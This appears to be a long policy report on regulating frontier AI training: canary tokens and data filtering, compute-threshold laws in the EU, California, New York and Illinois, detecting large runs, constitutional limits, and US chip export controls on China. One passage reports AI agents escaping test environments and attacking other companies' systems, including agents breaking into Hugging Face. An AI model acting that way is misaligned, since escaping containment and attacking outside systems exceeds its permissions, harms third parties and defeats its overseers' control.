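Canary tokens are random strings that an author adds to a dangerous document and registers with a regulator. The regulator privately gives the strings to developers, who must search their corpora and remove any document that contains one. If a model later reproduces a string, its developer probably trained on the document. A developer could hide this by deleting the strings before training. Worse, anyone who had the list of strings could use it to search for the dangerous documents, so the regulator would have to be careful about who received it.

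Under mandatory filtering, a government agency would set safety criteria and auditors would check that developers applied them. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering can add little to the cost of training. A mandate works well for developers who are willing to filter but might not do so otherwise. However, someone outside the agency's reach can still train on the unfiltered text, which stays on the web.

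Reporting would require large developers to show their pretraining and post-training data to a government auditor. Vendors would report too, so the auditor could compare what a vendor sold with what a developer declared. This comparison could catch a careless omission, but not text that a developer crawled or generated itself. Hausenloy and colleagues also describe "proof of training data", techniques for checking whether particular data produced a given model. These could expose a false report, but an auditor would still need access to the developer's records.

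Better security for datasets works even if the developer is dishonest. A vendor that encrypts its files and limits which employees can open them makes the data harder for anyone to steal. The alleged theft from Mercor suggests that some vendors' security is weak, and a government could require higher standards as a condition of federal contracts. Better security wouldn't restrict data that a vendor chooses to sell.

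Customer checks fill that gap by requiring vendors to verify buyers' identities and disclose them to the government. They could work against a foreign developer who would never obey an American filtering rule, because the American vendor has to comply. The obvious way for the developer to evade the checks is to buy through a front company in a third country. This evasion is harder for environments that the vendor and developer must spend months adjusting together to suit a particular model than for a finished file, which a middleman can quickly resell.

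## What do existing laws require of large training runs, and how far could they go?

Training a large model takes a lot of compute whether the text comes from the open web or a paid vendor. Lawmakers who want to supervise the largest models have therefore mostly relied on compute thresholds. A developer has few or no extra duties unless its model exceeds the threshold.

### The thresholds and the duties attached to them

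President Biden set the first threshold in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws of their own.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | In force | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | October 2023 to January 2025 | Tell the federal government about planned and current runs, security measures and safety tests | $10,000 and a year in prison for wilfully withholding information |
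| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing |
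| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York |

(The penalty for the executive order comes from the Defense Production Act, the law Biden used to require the reports. The million-dollar fines in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.)

The three state laws define a frontier model in nearly the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian act, counts pretraining and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as risks that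 a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The company writes this framework itself, and the act doesn't require it to promise that it will ever stop training. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a voluntary promise to pause a dangerous run could become binding. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but doesn't decide whether a run should go ahead.

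None of the five measures forbids a training run because of its size, though New York's and Illinois's come closest. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its current form, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same condition. This is registration rather than licensing, because the disclosure only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and neither text lists grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A developer that refuses to register risks penalties of $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

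The larger fines are also small compared with the cost of training. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 89 million GPU-hours at the speed the chips achieved in training Apertus, the Swiss model described earlier. That would cost $178 million at $2 an hour, and a $1 million fine would add less than 1 per cent. The European penalty could matter much more, since a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

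Legislators proposed stricter rules, but later weakened them or lost them to a veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some systems. An analysis for the California State Assembly says legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York also cut its maximum fines by 90 per cent, which left them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned large developers from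 releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act does not include that ban.

State laws can still affect developers across the country. Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws have become a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state, so a company can't avoid it just by training in Texas.

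The EU bans some AI systems outright because of what they do. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December nobody may sell or use a system in the EU that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies regardless of model size, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

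### How would a regulator learn about a run?

For now, regulators mostly depend on developers to report large training runs. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the Commission should usually hear about one before it finishes.

The American states get less warning of training runs. California requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a model, and to provide regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The New York and Illinois filings identify a company but don't describe its training runs. A developer could therefore finish training a model before it had to tell any of these states about it. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements, so it could probably get earlier notice without a new law.

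A dishonest developer would still leave physical evidence. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, it would need about 37,000 chips running at the speed achieved in training Apertus. At the power use Sastry and colleagues give for H100 chips, the cluster would draw more than 46 megawatts, not counting cooling. A cluster that size is hard to hide from a grid operator or a satellite. Spreading the run over a year would reduce the cluster to about 10,000 chips and 13 megawatts, but delay the model by almost nine months.

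The European threshold is ten times lower, so a 100-day run just above it needs only about 3,700 chips and 5 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres use more power than that, so electricity records are much better evidence of a frontier-scale run than of one just over the European threshold. Even for a frontier-scale run, an inspector would have to examine the developer's logs to confirm that the cluster was training a model.

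Cloud providers know which customers rent their chips and for how long, so they can calculate the most compute a customer could have used. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes how Biden's order would have made American providers check their customers' identities, so that officials could see whether foreign developers were training models in American data centres. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order. A developer could also divide its work among several providers so that none saw the whole run, and a company with its own data centre has no provider to report it.

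Bernabei and colleagues also discuss software built into chips that could record whether a run had passed a threshold without reading the training data. They warn that companies would worry about who received the records and how securely the government kept them. American courts might also limit such inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. A law requiring cloud companies to hand over customer records would probably need to give the companies that chance.

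Employees may be the most useful source of information about a large training run, because it involves too many people to keep secret easily. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to the Assembly's analysis.

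A company would probably struggle to hide a training run well above 10^26 FLOP from a determined government in its own country, but none of the American laws in the table yet creates a team of inspectors to look for hidden runs.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that never offers a model in the EU can largely ignore these powers. For one that does, the most direct sanction is having the finished model withdrawn from sale. The AI Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run.

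The AI Office began with requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests, and notes that a request does not imply a breach.

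ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and which of these incidents had happened in Europe. In the best-known case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed the required reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

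Her account shows that even honest companies can report only what they have noticed. Training compute is easier to report than an agent's behaviour, since a developer has to schedule and pay for every chip-hour. The EU's difficulty in learning about incidents therefore doesn't mean it would miss a large run.

Virkkunen has also argued that a company that believes its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She was talking about selling the system, which is what the AI Act mainly regulates. Under the act's safety duties, developers remain largely free to choose their training text.

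The Commission is preparing for long investigations. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work to an advisory forum on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December the Commission had not publicly announced a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations are possible.

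### Voluntary reviews in the United States

The US federal government has no compute threshold in force. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for government review before release. A review can last up to 30 days and focuses on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, according to a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq. Officials are supposed to identify the relevant models by testing what they can do, so a powerful model trained with less compute could qualify. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and it applies to release rather than training.

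Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had given the government an advance look. The company had 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' citizenship, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The analysis on Mondaq raises the question of how voluntary the reviews are when the government can respond this way. A developer that wants to avoid such an order has a strong reason to cooperate, even without a legal duty.

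On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit). Gizmodo reported in October that he had chosen Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

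The accord could still influence training if an auditor warned a board about a planned run and the board listened. But the company would make the final decision, and the government could not fine it for going ahead. The accord also doesn't bind a developer that refuses to sign.

### What could an American president order under existing law?

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives the president two powers that might apply to training. The first is to demand information from industry, which Biden used to require developers to report large training runs. Critics thought this stretched a law meant for wartime production, but the act expressly allows the government to collect information about industries important to national defence. Another president could probably revive the requirement with a similar order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

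The act also lets the president put defence contracts ahead of commercial ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. He could try to reserve new chips or data-centre capacity for military work, which would leave less for commercial training. An order telling a company to leave its existing chips idle would be much harder to justify, because the act exists to increase and direct production. Nothing in it clearly authorises a general limit on the size of AI models.

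Export control law covers goods, software and technology that leave the United States. It can also apply inside the country when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreign nationals, so an order covering training software could badly disrupt work there. But the law offers no obvious way to stop American staff from training a model at home for American customers. The regulations also generally exempt published information, so they do not cover most public training text.

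A president who went further without Congress would face two difficult precedents. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. A national ceiling on AI training would almost certainly be such a decision.

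Congress could give that authorisation. Training is a commercial activity in a national market, and Congress already regulates some dangerous research. The Atomic Energy Act requires licences to possess certain nuclear materials, and a 2002 law requires laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens to register with the government. Both laws apply to scientists as well as companies. A licence for training runs above a set amount of computation could follow the same model, although nuclear material and anthrax are much more clearly dangerous than a large training run.

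Congress could also loosen restrictions by passing a national law that is weaker than the current state laws and overrides them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

### Is training a form of speech?

An American law that limited training would also face a free speech objection under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens. If training counts as speech, requiring permission before a run looks like a prior restraint.

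*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best precedent for a government that fears a catastrophe. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article contained secrets under the Atomic Energy Act, even though it was based on public documents and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication because the possible harm was so great. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

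The dispute resembles the problem of public training data because the author had assembled something alarming from public sources. It suggests that a judge might accept a restraint if the government showed a sufficiently grave and specific danger. But it is a weak precedent, because no appeals court ruled on the order and the information became public anyway.

*Bernstein v. United States* favours developers. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to communicate ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court then withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its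 rules before the rehearing.

The panel in *Bernstein* did not hold that all software is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges gave the government more freedom to regulate what the code did when someone ran it than what it communicated to readers.

Training is further from ordinary speech than either program. During a run, chips adjust billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument or a story, and the developer communicates nothing to the public. A ceiling on FLOP also applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on tax law. If a court agreed, it would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card in protest. The government would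 have to show that the rule served an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricted expression no more than necessary.

Developers can reasonably answer that a government can suppress speech by restricting what people need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. Developers could compare compute to ink and point out that a high compute threshold also singles out a few large companies. They could add that choosing a corpus involves editorial judgement, and that the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

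Compute thresholds have a safety rationale that Minnesota's ink tax lacked. Lawmakers chose them because they expect the largest models to be the most dangerous, whereas Minnesota had no public-safety reason for taxing the largest newspapers more heavily. Courts also let governments apply safety rules to businesses that produce speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, despite the owner's right to sell books.

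Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, let alone whether the calculations that produce the model are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to rule, at an early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if higher courts protect the output, they could still treat training as conduct rather than speech.

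A narrow licensing rule for very large runs would have a reasonable chance in court if Congress passed it on good evidence, set clear criteria and gave developers a quick appeal. A permanent ban on all training would probably fail because it would cover harmless models along with dangerous ones. Even a ban limited to runs above 10^26 FLOP would need evidence that the size of a run is a good guide to the model's danger. Developers would point to smaller models with similar abilities and ask why safety tests, which are less restrictive than a ban, would not be enough.

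This objection applies more strongly to restrictions on data than to restrictions on compute. A rule against training on instructions for making weapons depends on what the text communicates, and American courts usually judge such rules most strictly. The mandatory filtering proposed in the previous section would therefore need a stronger justification than a neutral compute ceiling. The government's case is even weaker when the text is public, because it would be forbidding a company to analyse what any citizen may read.

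Reporting duties restrict developers less, but the First Amendment also limits when the government can force people to speak. xAI makes that argument against California's training-data law. A confidential report of a run's total FLOP should be easier to defend than a public essay about catastrophic risk, because the report would be purely factual.

The government's motive also matters. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (June 2026), by Tori Noble and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. The foundation, which also backed Bernstein's case, supported Anthropic in its lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute is about Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, not training. But courts would have a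 strong reason to intervene if a president used a licensing system to punish a critic. A law with fixed thresholds leaves less room for such abuse than case-by-case orders do.

Other democracies have different constitutional limits. In Britain, courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so Parliament could ban large training runs. The EU's courts would ask whether a ban was proportionate to its purpose and respected the freedom to run a business and do research. They usually give legislators more room to restrict commercial activity than American courts give legislators to restrict speech. A European ban would probably face less legal resistance than an American one, but most of the largest developers train their models in the United States or China.

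## Do chip export controls stop training abroad?

A laboratory in Beijing has no reason to file a safety report in California, and an American judge can't order it to stop a training run. The United States has instead tried to limit what Chinese developers can train by withholding chips. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and until the end of 2025 its policy was normally to refuse one.

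### Why chips can be withheld

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the training chips on the market but don't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's H200, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. TSMC prints its most advanced chips with machines that only ASML can build. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory.

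The United States can regulate this whole chain because every stage relies on some American software or equipment. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence to go to China even if it never passes through the United States.

Chips that have already reached China are as hard to recall as a downloaded corpus, and they can run for years. But nobody can copy them as they can a corpus, and they fall further behind each time competitors buy a faster generation. Export controls therefore take effect slowly, as those chips become outdated.

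### From a ban to licensed sales

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections, which it could still sell to China. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

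By then BIS had closed that gap. In October 2023 it dropped connection speed as a criterion and added "performance density", roughly a chip's speed relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries to stop sales through middlemen. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has good memory. The government banned that too in April 2025, then relented in July.

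BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Two more rules followed in January 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). One set out how chip factories must check their customers. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and smaller orders. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

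In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). BIS formalized the change in January 2026 and began to judge applications case by case. Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed in place.

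Supporters of selling the H200 argued that scarcity had pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials hoped controlled sales would slow China's progress towards independence while withholding the best chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that a country's total computing power matters more than the speed of any single chip, so selling China large numbers of older chips would give away the American advantage.

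### How many chips arrived?

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to congressional records described in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. But none had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that very few had shipped (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)).

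The main obstacle to importing Nvidia's H200 chips was the Chinese government, which doesn't want its companies to depend on American chips. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

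Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* puts the price of an H200 at about $27,000. At that price, the sales would amount to at most 89,000 H200s, a tenth of the number approved, and the stock in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may therefore not yet have sold all the chips in Hong Kong, or the estimate of that stock may be too high. In November the company said it had stopped the licensed shipments but did not explain why.

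Chinese laboratories lacked chips in 2026 both because of American export controls and because their own government kept out chips that the US government had approved for sale. They still couldn't legally import Blackwell chips at all. Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, according to CNA.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, most likely around 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases, advertisements and traders' accounts. In *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a senator's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth over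 $100 million each.

Prosecutors have caught some of the people involved. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case about exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, which would be about 6,000 chips at $27,000 each. The Commerce Department also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, and that Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

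Prices are better evidence of how far smuggling relieves the shortage. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, CNA reports, around three times the price a year earlier. In late 2025 Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. The comparison is rough because a module is less than a complete server, but buyers would hardly pay that much more if smugglers could bring in enough chips to meet demand. Beijing's import limits also help keep the price high.

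### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. From 2023 its rules required a licence to send chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they did not expressly mention renting. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips, and Chinese developers rented time on them.

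The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced computing on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that they know provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among these countries. The rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule as well.

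The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its calculations. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed it. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings, because linked data centres count as one. A seller must find out who its customer's customers are, and if the data centre's operator won't tell it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the Chinese users.

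The new rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. It also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, and an operator could falsely claim that its system qualifies. The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. BIS now also says its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's computing power, which surprised many of the companies concerned.

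Renting may have supplied far more computing power than the licensed sales did. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even the lower figure is more than four times Nvidia's annual revenue from licensed Chinese sales, based on its last reported quarter. Nvidia expects no loss because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If Jefferies is right about the lost business and Nvidia is right about the waiting customers, the rule would move a lot of computing power from Chinese customers to others without reducing Nvidia's revenue.

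### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include three further measures in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The measures were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips |
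| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling key chipmaking equipment to China, and apply American rules to their companies if they refuse |

Eastland says the Overwatch ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. For Blackwell chips, the ban would mainly put existing policy into law, so that a president could not trade it away in a negotiation, as Trump did with the H200 ban.

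The MATCH Act could do more in the long run, because it targets China's ability to make its own chips. The version introduced in April named Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and three other Chinese companies, and gave allies 150 days to adopt similar controls, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Negotiators have since softened the bill. It would now let ASML's engineers maintain restricted machines in China with American permission, where the earlier text would have banned such work. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has reason to resist.

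### China's own chips

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes them. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, so SMIC has to expose each wafer several times on older ones, which is slower and ruins more chips. The controls on high-bandwidth memory create a second shortage.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* gives an estimate of 200,000 Ascend 910B chips produced in China in 2025, compared with over 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to install that year. The comparison is crude because the Chinese figure is based on the assumption that output didn't grow from the year before, and the American one combines chips of very different speeds. Chinese production may also have risen considerably since then.

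In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, Moolenaar said that a recent improvement in Huawei's chips relied on parts the company had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip would probably be worse if Huawei had to rely on Chinese factories alone (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). Moolenaar wants tighter controls, so he has a motive to stress Huawei's weakness. But if he is right, counting Huawei's Ascend chips overstates what China can make on its own.

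### What strong Chinese models can and can't prove

The controls have not stopped training abroad. Chinese laboratories have kept producing strong models under them, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026. This is unsurprising given the number of chips involved. The table below assumes H100-class chips in a single cluster, running at the speed achieved in training the Swiss model Apertus.

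| Number of chips | Where the number comes from | Time for a run like Apertus | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | Most H100s under the new remote-access limit | 11 months | 13 years |
| 10,000 | H200s that several Chinese companies each obtained | 25 days | 1 year |
| 140,000 | Middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 | 2 days | 26 days |
| 879,000 | Chips approved for sale to China | 7 hours | 4 days |

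The last two rows show what the whole supply of smuggled or approved chips could do if one laboratory had all of it, which none does. But a company with 10,000 H200s can train a model like Apertus in under a month, and export controls can't realistically keep a country of China's size from training at that scale. A frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all 10,000 chips for a year, by which time competitors would have moved on to newer models.

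Whether the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories is a separate question, and we can't answer it from the quality of their models. We would need to know what the same laboratories would have trained with as many chips as they wanted, which nobody can observe.

A simple calculation shows how a serious shortage could still leave a laboratory close behind. Let *g* be the factor by which the laboratory's effective compute grows each year, counting both additional chips and better algorithms. If a rival has *r* times as much effective compute, the laboratory reaches the rival's present level after this many years:

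ln(r) / ln(g)

If training compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory with a quarter of its rival's compute is about seven months behind, and one with a tenth is a year behind. Chinese laboratories could therefore have a large shortage of chips even though their models trail American ones by only several months. If export controls also slow a laboratory's growth from tenfold to fivefold a year, the delay from a tenfold disadvantage increases to about 17 months.

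A company short of chips will also protect its most important training run and make cuts elsewhere. It can run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers or put off smaller projects, and its best model may show little sign of these cuts. Beijing seems to encourage this rationing. CNA cites a July report that officials would let companies import limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to prioritise Chinese chips for running finished models.

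The quality of Chinese models is weak evidence of how well export controls work, because it also depends on chips bought legally before each ban, chips rented abroad, published research and perhaps distillation of American models. The H800s that trained DeepSeek V3 were legal when Nvidia sold them, so the model is better evidence of where BIS set the limit in 2022 than of whether anyone enforced it. If Chinese models fell further behind, that wouldn't show that the controls were working either, because the cause could be a lack of money or customers.

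The laboratories' own statements are more direct evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its late-2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because the company had used less compute to train it. A company has some reason to exaggerate a shortage, since doing so makes its engineers look more ingenious and may persuade Washington to relax the rules. But admitting a weakness in its own model also makes that model harder to promote. Both statements came before V4, so they don't show how short of compute DeepSeek was in 2026.

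Measurements of total capacity are consistent with these statements. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China had 15 per cent. Epoch knew of only a minority of the world's clusters and sorted them by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese. The gap is not entirely due to export controls, because American companies also spend much more on data centres.

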